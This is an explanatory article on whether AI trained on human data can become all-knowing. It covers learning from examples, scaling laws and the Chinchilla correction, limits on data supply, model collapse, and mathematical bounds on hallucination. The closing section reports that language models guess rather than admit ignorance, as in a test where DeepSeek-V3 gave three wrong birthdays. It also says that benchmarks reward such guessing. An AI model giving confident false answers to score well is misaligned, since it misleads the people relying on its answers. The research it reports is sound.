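# Can AI Trained on Human Data Become All-Knowing? What Learning from Examples Can and Cannot Do

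## Learning from examples, and what being all-knowing would require

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn this way, mostly from things people made, such as web pages, books and computer code. Some people expect that a system with enough examples will end up knowing everything, while others hold that a system that learns from human work can never know more than the humans did. Whether either view is right depends on what learning from examples involves.

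### What training changes

An e-mail filter, for example, learns from messages that someone has already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. These messages are its training data. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a study from 2000, used 2,893 of them, of which 481 were spam that one of the researchers had received and 2,412 came from a mailing list for linguists.

A simple spam filter has one adjustable number, called a parameter, for each word. Suppose the parameters are +2 for "prize", +1 for "free" and −3 for "syllable". A message with "free" and "prize" in it scores 3, which a standard formula converts to a 95% probability of spam. A message with "free" and "syllable" scores −2, or about 12%. Training sets these parameters using messages already labelled as spam or legitimate. For each message, the training program calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability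 that the filter gave to the correct label. The penalty for the 95% message is 0.05 if it was spam and 3.05 if it was legitimate. The average penalty is called the loss, and the program repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers it. Anyone can then use the resulting list of numbers to score a new message.

A language model is the same arrangement on a vast scale. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a number. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, illustrate this with "The cat sat on the mat", which might become 10, 123, 56, 21, 90, 78. The model takes in the sequence so far and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer. For a training text of N tokens,

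loss = −(1/N) × the sum, over every position t, of log P(token t, given all the tokens before it).

A model that gave "mat" a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it 1% would have a loss of 4.6. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, for how the loss falls as data, model size or computation grows.

This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Felin and Holweg estimate that the latest models in early 2024 were trained on about 13 trillion tokens of text. A person reading 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 164,000 years to read that much. They estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, assuming 20,000 words a day. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the child, at most a few thousand words a day,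 so the gap may be even wider.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not enough to make it a dependable assistant. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that score well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the usual procedure in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model takes perhaps thousands of steps towards solving a problem, and the grade its solution receives becomes the training signal for every step that led to it. In mathematics and programming, the grade can come from a checker, such as a proof verifier or a program test. Where no checker exists, developers can collect human judgements and train a second system to predict them. In a March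 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever pointed out that people train only this scoring system, while the attempts it scores come from the AI. Present-day models therefore learn partly from material that no person wrote.

A model's parameters stay fixed in ordinary use, but it can still pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most probable output.

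### Why a good test score can mislead

Researchers usually test a filter on messages that they set aside before training. Correct performance on cases that were not among the training examples is called generalisation. It is the purpose of training, since a stored list would be enough to recognise old messages. How the filter handles new messages depends partly on its inductive bias, which is its preference for some rules over others that fit the same examples.

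The set-aside messages come from the same source as the training messages, so they share its training distribution, meaning the kinds of cases that supply the data and how often each occurs. In the collection from 2000, all the legitimate mail came from linguists. A filter that treated "syllable" as a sign of legitimate mail would do well on the set-aside messages but be of little use to a plumber. The researchers acknowledged that their legitimate messages were more topic-specific than most people's mail. How often each kind of case occurs also matters. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper from 2004, noted that the share of spam differs between people and over time, and that a filter that beats another where 80% of the mail is spam may lose to it where 40% is.

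A case is out-of-distribution if it appears rarely or never in the training distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases in training and those in use. Mail filters face such shifts constantly because spammers change their products and wording. The review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) concluded that a filter has to track these changes and adapt quickly.

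Held-out scores can hide all this. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* (2025), three methods of detecting phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving away passwords or money) reached between 99.9% and 100% accuracy on 3,000 test examples. The researchers distrusted the result and attributed it to an unusually clean dataset. Near-identical messages can also inflate a score. Criminals send one template thousands of times with small changes, and *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) warns that a random split then puts copies of the same template into both the training set and the test set.

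*Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026) tested its detector both on repeated random splits of the data and on sources of mail left out of training. The random splits agreed closely with the main test, which would normally be reassuring. But when one collection made up entirely of malicious e-mails was held back, accuracy on it was 0.29, meaning the detector missed about seven in ten. The failure was partial. Averaged over the four sources that contained both good and bad mail, the system ranked messages by suspiciousness nearly as well as under a random split (0.71 against 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The cut-off above which a message counts as an attack did not carry over.

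Losses are often milder than that. *AURA* (2026) collects results from earlier studies. In one of them, the score of Gmail's spam filter fell from 0.968 to 0.888, where 1 is perfect, after a language model reworded the phishing messages. Sometimes there is hardly any loss. The detector in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) caught 910 of 913 fraudulent text messages from a newer collection gathered by others. That collection contained no honest messages, so the result doesn't measure false alarms. The researchers also found that their own training data, from 2012 to 2024, already covered largely the same kinds of message. A high score on data from a new source therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can handle new kinds of cases.

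### Two opposite claims

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman stated the optimistic claim plainly at a conference of economists in 2017. In the printed version, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019), he calls the brain a computer made of meat with "no magic there", and finds it hard to imagine that, with enough data, anything will remain that only humans can do. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, went further in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024). He conjectured that any pattern found in nature "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm", meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one.

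Kahneman compared AI with human ability, and Hassabis limited his claim to patterns in nature, so neither promised omniscience. In a later conversation with Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis said more cautiously that "maybe in the limit most natural systems" are learnable. The strongest form of the claim, that enough data gives all knowledge, takes their reasoning as far as it will go.

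For language models, the argument is based on prediction. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a physics professor answering a student's question for the first time. No earlier text contains the answer, so a system that predicts it has to reproduce the professor's reasoning about physics. Such a system would need a world model, an internal representation of how a domain works that it can also use for questions it wasn't trained on. This argument shows what very good prediction would require, but not whether training can achieve it. Sutskever himself said in 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

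Felin and Sako make the opposite claim most firmly in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a column in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They argue that AI, because it learns from the past, has "no mechanism" for predicting or producing anything original that lies far outside its training data. They reason that a system's output is a function of its input, that its input is a record of the past, and that statistics about the past cannot produce what the past does not contain. People, they say, can disbelieve the data, form a theory and test it. Felin and Holweg make the same case at length, using the example of heavier-than-air flight.

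Some of the evidence in the column is out of date. It cites ARC, a set of visual puzzles that its designer kept off the internet, on which people still clearly outperformed every AI system at the end of 2024. Newer systems have since scored far higher on the original version of the test. But the argument is about what is possible in principle, so it does not depend on one set of puzzles. It relies mainly on the step from "a function of past data" to "no more than past data", but a function of some data can produce something that isn't in the data, just as the sum of several numbers need not be one of them.

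According to *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025), Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, says that systems trained on human text lack the human capacity to generate new knowledge through experience. He would have AI learn from its own experience instead, so he attributes the limit to training on a fixed body of text rather than to machines in general.

### Four kinds of things to know

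A literally all-knowing system would give the right answer to every question that has one. This would take at least four kinds of knowledge, which require very different things of a learner.

Some facts are recorded in the training data. For example, Ohm's law (the current through a resistor equals the voltage divided by the resistance) appears in many textbooks and problem sets. A learner only needs to learn it and reproduce it when asked.

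Other facts follow from the data even though nobody has stated them. The product of two particular forty-digit numbers is almost certainly not written down anywhere, yet the rules of arithmetic determine every digit. Outside mathematics, such inferences are less exact. Hassabis's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures over several decades, and the system learned enough from these to predict structures for the 200 million proteins known to science. Hassabis calls the results approximately correct and good enough for practical purposes. A fact can also follow from what is known but take far too much computation to derive. The rules of Go determine the best move in any position, but the game has about 10^170 positions, too many to go through.

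Other facts need a new observation or experiment. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) built a short-circuit experiment with diodes, measured it, and had a language model write a script to generate the same measurements. Even with the full procedure in the prompt, the generated data lay entirely in the wrong voltage range, and voltage, current and resistance agreed with one another far more exactly than readings from real instruments do. They take this as proof that such models cannot go beyond their training data, but one circuit is little evidence for so broad a claim. A good physicist might have got the range right and added realistic noise, but no physicist could have supplied the actual readings without the apparatus.

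It is not always clear which discoveries could be made from existing data and which need new observations. Hassabis proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says the answer for today's systems is "clearly no". By 1910, astronomers had long recorded the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that the theory explains, so part of the evidence was already available. But they did not observe the sun bending starlight, which persuaded many people that the theory was true, until an eclipse in 1919.

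The last group consists of questions that no procedure can answer in general. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Many individual cases are easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method gives the right answer in every case. When Manyika asked whether results like this limit what computation can achieve, Hassabis agreed that they do.

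The two claims barely conflict over recorded facts, though it is still unclear how reliably a model learns something that only a handful of pages mention. They conflict directly over unstated consequences, since Hassabis's conjecture implies that a model can reach them and Felin and Sako's argument implies that it can't. For facts that need a new measurement, much depends on whether the learner is allowed to act and gather its own data, as Sutton wants, or has to rely on what people have already written. For the halting problem, more data may not be the right kind of help.

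## How performance improves as examples are added

Solid measurements support the expectation that more data will bring broader competence. A language model's loss falls as researchers add training text, and the curve is so regular that they can estimate a large model's loss from the results of small ones. The curve also flattens, so each further improvement takes more text than the one before.

### The first scaling laws

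Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Where the amount of text was the limiting factor, the loss closely followed

loss = (54 trillion / D)^0.095,

with D standing for the number of training tokens. This is a power law, which means that multiplying D by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Doubling the text leaves about 94% of the loss, whether a model goes from one billion tokens to two or from ten billion to twenty.

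The gains carried over to other kinds of text. Kaplan and colleagues also measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web. It was higher than the loss on the kind of text the models were trained on, but the gap stayed roughly constant as both fell. This is good evidence that the improvement was broad, although all these collections are ordinary writing and the trend may not hold for, say, unfamiliar puzzles.

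Training takes more computation as the model or the number of tokens grows, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a developer with ten times the computing budget should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers mostly built bigger models and kept the text at around 300 billion tokens.

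### The Chinchilla formula and its correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were badly short of data. They proposed the formula

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other five symbols are constants that the team fitted to results from more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. A/N^a is the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the exponent a sets how quickly that part shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the part that comes from the limited amount of text, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as D grows. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become.

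The exponents a and b are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that the best ratio of tokens to parameters then hardly changes with the amount of computation, so model and data should grow roughly in proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this against Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. With about the same amount of computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, against 60% for Gopher. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall without any documents to consult, it scored 35.5% against 28%. Since Chinchilla had only a quarter as many parameters in which to store facts, the extra text probably explains most of the improvement, though the team also made small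 changes to the text mixture and the training method.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier advice partly on a fixed timetable for shrinking the training adjustments, which made short training runs look worse than they had to. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and found three other causes: the computation used by the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up phase, and training settings that need to vary with model size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from the earlier advice to the 2022 formula was equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times as much computation, with larger gains for larger models.

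The formula's constants needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The printed formula fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding. The original paper gave b as 0.28, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens the rounding inflates the data term by about 13%. The fit was also poor because the fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. This mistake also made the error margins so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it would take about 600,000 training runs to achieve such precision.

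| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Data needed to halve B/D^b | 11.4 times as much | 6.7 times as much |
| Data needed to cut B/D^b to a tenth | about 3,200 times as much | about 540 times as much |

The last two rows depend only on the exponent b. Halving B/D^b requires doubling D^b, so D has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/b). With b = 0.2849 the factor is 2^3.51, or 11.4, and with b = 0.3658 it is 2^2.73, or 6.7.

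With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss comes to about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor, 0.08 comes from the model's size and 0.075 from the limited text. Halving the part from limited text would take 9.3 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion and lower the loss to 1.94. A second halving would take 62 trillion tokens and a third about 410 trillion.

The smaller multiplier therefore makes the correction look more encouraging than it is. More data shrinks the data-dependent part of the loss faster than Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, but for a model like Chinchilla that part is only about half as large as they estimated, and the floor is higher. The new exponent is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five training runs in which the model had very little text for its size. With those runs included, b rises to 0.45, and halving the data-dependent part of the loss takes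 only 4.6 times the data.

### What the floor means

Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin. The best possible predictor gives each side a probability of 50%, so its loss is 0.69 per toss, and a million more recorded tosses would not lower that loss. Text contains the same kind of uncertainty. Many names could follow "My sister's name is", and a model whose probabilities exactly matched how often people write each name would still usually predict the wrong one. E, which information theorists call the entropy of the text, is the average of this remaining uncertainty over all the tokens.

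The floor depends on the kind of text and how it is cut into tokens. No one has observed a model at the floor, so the estimates come from extending a fitted curve to infinite size and data. They range from 1.69 in the original fit to 1.89 when Besiroglu and colleagues included the five odd runs. Kaplan and colleagues had no floor in their formula, although they noted that the curve would have to level off before it reached zero. Their exponent of 0.095 therefore describes the whole loss and can't be compared directly with 0.366, which describes only one part of it.

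A model at the floor would know everything that helps to predict text of the kind it trained on, including how often people make particular mistakes. It would not be all-knowing, because it would still lack any fact that the text gives no clue to.

### Why the curve is a power law

One explanation is that some things are useful to know far more often than others. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model either has or lacks. Knowing English word order helps predict a large share of tokens, while knowing the date of an obscure treaty helps predict very few. If a model needs 1,000 examples to learn each piece, it will learn a piece that matters for one token in a thousand after a million tokens, and a piece that matters for one token in a billion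 after a trillion.

This leads to a power law if we rank the pieces by how often they are useful and assume that the usefulness of the piece at rank k is proportional to 1/k^(1+s), for some s > 0. With D tokens of text, the model learns every piece down to rank n, the last one for which the text has enough examples, and n grows in proportion to D^(1/(1+s)). The remaining avoidable loss comes from the pieces below rank n, whose combined usefulness is proportional to 1/n^s. Substituting for n gives a power law in D, with avoidable loss proportional to 1/D^(s/(1+s)).

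Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem made of 500 small tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits of a 100-digit string was odd or even. Some tasks appeared far more often than others. Networks trained on between 10,000 and 5 million examples learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. Each task went fairly abruptly from unsolved to solved, yet the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly along a power law. Because the researchers built this structure into the data, the experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not whether language has the same structure.

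Some evidence counts against this account, which predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size. Kaplan and colleagues measured the reverse, 0.095 for data and 0.076 for size, and Besiroglu and colleagues found the two nearly equal. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) makes a similar objection and offers a variant in which the exponents for model size and training steps are equal, but it does not claim that this variant fully describes scaling either.

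The other main explanation treats learning as filling in the gaps between known points. If we estimate temperatures from a set of thermometers, halving the distance between them takes twice as many thermometers along a road and four times as many across a field. If temperature depended on d independent factors, we would need 2^d times as many. When we estimate a smooth quantity by drawing straight lines between neighbouring points, halving the distance between the points cuts the error to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. The squared error is therefore proportional to 1/(number of points)^(4/d).

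Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, apply this reasoning to the number of parameters, treating each parameter roughly like a thermometer. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traces the exponent for data to the same d, the data's intrinsic dimension. This is the number of independent, task-relevant ways in which examples differ, and it is usually far smaller than the number of raw measurements. A photograph may have a million pixels, but a much shorter list of facts about shape, pose and lighting could contain most of the information needed to classify it.

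Sharma and Kaplan's prediction worked well for small networks trained to imitate other small networks, where the researchers could set the dimension themselves, but poorly for language models. The measured exponent for GPT-type models implied a dimension of about 53, but a direct measurement gave at least 90. This doesn't refute the theory, which strictly sets only a minimum for the exponent.

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, claim the first theory that uses the text itself to predict the exponent for data. They measure how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the model is given more of the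 preceding text. With no adjustable constants, their formula closely matched the curves for small models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. Both collections are tiny and uniform compared with a commercial model's training data, so the theory has not yet been shown to hold for commercial models.

### What the average hides

At a loss of 1.97, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%. At the floor of 1.82, the probability would be 16%. This small difference plainly understates how much a model like Chinchilla still had to learn in 2022.

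However, the average loss weights each skill by how often it comes up. Suppose a model masters a skill that affects one token in a million, and its loss on that token drops from 5 to 0. The average falls by 0.000005. A thousand such skills would lower it by 0.005, about half the smallest difference Besiroglu and colleagues could read off the chart. Yet someone who needs one of those skills would get a correct answer instead of a useless one.

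Michaud and colleagues examined this in real language models by recording the loss on about 10 million individual tokens at several model sizes. Most tokens had a loss close to zero. The average loss came mainly from hard tokens, to which the models gave a probability of between roughly one in 30 and one in 1,000. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but more often it fell over several sizes, perhaps because several skills each helped a little. The average loss can therefore fall smoothly even if some abilities appear suddenly, and it can't be used to predict which ability will appear next.

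A model can also be developing an ability while its score stays flat. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built useful internal features while still performing badly, then mastered the whole task quite suddenly. So a poor score at one amount of data is weak evidence that more data won't help. A low loss doesn't prove ability either. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that loss can be an imperfect guide to performance on language tasks.

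### Counting the examples of one concept

A more direct approach is to count how many examples of a particular thing a model has seen and test how well the model handles it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this for models that connect pictures with text in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They took 4,029 concepts, such as goldfish, abbeys and brushing teeth, from 27 sets of test tasks and searched for them in five public training collections of between 3 million and 400 million captioned images. They counted a picture as an example of a concept only if the concept appeared in the caption and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture.

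They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, and 24 generated images from text. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples grew by the same factor. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of some bird added ten percentage points of accuracy, the next ten points would take a total of 10,000 pictures, and the ten after that 100,000. This is what the title means by exponential data. The pattern appeared for both types of model and in all the training collections.

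The researchers tested whether models do better on common concepts simply because the training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million image-caption pairs most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million. Performance dropped substantially, but the relationship between frequency and performance remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pairs with a different mix of concepts.

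These checks don't rule out that common things are also easier to recognise, because the study compared different concepts with one another. A wormsnake, for example, is both rarer online than a dog and harder to tell from its relatives. An experiment that added pictures of a single concept and changed nothing else would show how much frequency itself contributes. The main measure for the image generators was also an automatic score for how attractive their pictures were, which is a poor test of whether a model can draw an ocarina accurately. However, the researchers report similar trends on other measures, including human ratings.

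The result matters because most concepts are rare. In every collection, more than two-thirds of the concepts had an almost negligible share of the examples. Collecting more web data doesn't easily change this, since the same concepts tended to be rare in each collection. The researchers put 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, into a new test of about 130,000 images. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test of common objects. The gap was smaller for more capable models, so scale can reduce the problem. Language models have a similar problem with facts that few people write down.

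### How much human text there is

If every halving takes about seven times the data, the size of the supply matters a great deal. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the estimate, gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Based on the trends of the time, the researchers expected developers to be training on the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

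In the Chinchilla example, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for the second halving but not the third. A model trained on 13 trillion tokens, Felin and Holweg's estimate for the leading models of early 2024, has already used more data than Chinchilla. Training it on all 300 trillion tokens would give it 23 times as much data and shrink the data term to about a third of its size. These calculations extrapolate the formula far beyond the 500 billion tokens on which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it, so they indicate only the scale of the problem. They also don't cover recordings, images or private documents.

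*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on considerably more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. They do this because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reports that, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, but the benefit faded quickly after that. Villalobos and colleagues had already adjusted their estimate of 300 trillion tokens for repetition, so four passes would not raise it to 1,200 trillion.

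Too much repetition can make a model memorise its training text, which raises its loss on new text. The formula that the 2023 study proposed for repeated data cannot represent this because, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), it assumes that loss on new text never rises.

Better training methods can postpone the problem. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) simulated a future with plentiful computation and scarce text by training models on only 200 million tokens. The largest models did best with 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising. The researchers also trained several models separately and combined their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result, even with unlimited computation.

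A fivefold saving in data cuts the data term nearly in half. But 200 million tokens is about one 65,000th of what a leading model used in early 2024. The gains persisted at somewhat larger amounts, but the same factor may not hold at full scale. The method also takes a lot of extra computation, so it makes sense only when text is scarcer than computation.

### Text written by models

Villalobos and colleagues also mention synthetic data, meaning examples that a model generates. A developer might have a model rephrase web pages or write exercises on a subject. Developers can also have a system attempt tasks, check which attempts succeed, and use the results as examples. The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models get worse when trained on model output.

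In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write new training text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Over the generations, the output became repetitive and unrelated to the original subject matter. They called this model collapse.

When each model learns only from a sample of the previous model's output, rare content tends to disappear first. For example, if a word makes up one token in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 tokens will miss it entirely about 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample has no examples of the word to learn from. Each generation can lose more content this way, and later generations have no way to recover it.

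Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the damage comes from discarding earlier data. If each generation adds its synthetic text to the real text and everything produced since, the decline stops. They proved this for a simple statistical model and found the same pattern in experiments with language and image models. Shumailov and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the decline was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original data.

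A small calculation shows why keeping the data helps. Suppose someone estimates the average height in a country from 100 people, generates 100 artificial heights around that estimate, estimates the average again, and repeats. If each estimate uses only the latest batch, every round adds a random error of the same typical size, and after 100 rounds the expected squared error is 100 times what it was after the first. If each estimate uses all the batches so far, the new error in round n is divided by n. As a multiple of its first-round value, the expected squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65.

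New human writing on recent events is becoming harder for developers to separate from synthetic text. Pew Research Center cites a 2026 study by Dolezal and colleagues that put the AI-written share of new web content at 35%. The original human data is unlikely to vanish, because older collections still exist.

Keeping the old data does not make synthetic data informative. In the height example, the error never falls below its first-round value, because a thousand artificial heights contain no new information about real people. Generated examples can add information only when it comes from another source, such as a document the model is rewriting or a checker that removes wrong answers.

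## Facts that are seldom written down

The population of a small village may appear on only one web page, and a model that hasn't seen that page can't work out the number through general skill. The sizes of neighbouring villages narrow the range, but they don't show whether the answer is 412 or 431. Similarly, a person's name, job and home town leave all 365 birthdays possible. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls such facts arbitrary and contrasts them with systematic ones such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right once it has learned the rule. A model has to see an arbitrary fact to know it, so how many of these facts it knows depends on how many appear in its training text, how often they appear, and how much the model can store.

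### Estimating what a sample has missed

Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed without knowing what is missing. The method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the items that appear exactly once:

chance that the next observation is new ≈ items seen once / number of observations.

Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the collection. The estimate is then that about 200/1,000, or 20%, of further mentions will give birthdays that the collection lacks. If we pick one of the 1,000 mentions at random, the chance that its birthday appears in none of the other 999 is exactly 20%. The next mention from the same source should have about the same chance of giving a new birthday.

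The 20% is a share of future mentions, not of all birthdays. Most people's birthdays never come up in public text, so the collection probably lacks a far higher share of all birthdays. Kalai and Vempala note that where a few items are very common and most are rare, the fraction of distinct items that appear exactly once often stays constant, however large the collection grows.

### From missing facts to false statements

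A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces. Kalai and Vempala used the Good-Turing estimate to show that one kind of model must hallucinate at a certain rate, even under ideal conditions. In their set-up, the world never changes, every training document is true, and each contains at most one arbitrary fact. The model writes its own documents without a prompt.

The proof also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if statements it gives a certain probability occur in real text with that probability on average.

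Suppose that 20% of the mentions in the training text are of facts that appear only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of the statements in new text will be ones that were not in the training text. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly 20% of its probability to unfamiliar statements. If it produced only familiar ones, it would give them 100% of its probability, although they make up only 80% of new text. Because the facts are arbitrary, the model has no way to separate the true unfamiliar statements from the false ones. There are many more plausible combinations of author, title and year than there are real publications, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

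Kalai and Vempala's bound makes this precise. With 99% confidence, for a model trained on n documents,

rate of false statements ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 6.2/√n.

Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from calibrated ones. With 1,000 documents, the last term is 0.196 and cancels almost all of the 20%, but with a million it is only 0.006. Birthdays have just 364 wrong answers for each right one, so the term before it is 300/364, or 0.82, which is more than the 20%, and the bound guarantees nothing.

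The bound works best for details such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. Kalai and Vempala imagine a case in which half of all posts about such details are the only record of the event. About half of a calibrated model's statements of this kind would then be false. Authors and indexes list published articles in many places, so the proof does not explain why chatbots invent references, a notorious fault. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited storage may be the cause.

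The result also depends on the assumption that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true and equally likely to appear in text. Kalai and Vempala have a version that keeps only the assumption about truth, but its error term grows with the amount of training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

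In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They compare producing a true answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is true. A language model can act as the judge if we accept every answer to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that a calibrated model's rate of false answers is at least about twice the judge's error rate on an even mixture of true and false answers. For birthdays missing from the training data, the judge can do no better than guess at random, so its error rate is 50% and the lower bound on the model's rate of false answers is about 100%.

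The new bound from Kalai and colleagues also works for birthdays. It subtracts 2/364, compared with 300/364 in the older bound, but it requires more data. If 20% of a billion training examples are each the only one about their subject, a calibrated model gives false answers at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is barely higher than this, so nobody can raise the bound much. The rate assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training data. A user who asks mainly about obscure people would likely get more errors.

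### Guessing and declining to answer

A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed table of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in the sense the proof requires, because it isn't designed to match the training text. The bound therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, and later training can reduce hallucination while making calibration worse. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

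Models have often guessed instead of admitting ignorance. In May 2025, Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The team partly blames how developers test models for such guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined graded this way, and the other gave at most partial credit for admitting ignorance.

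"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state the confidence a model needs before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − 9(1 − p) points for answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 0.9.

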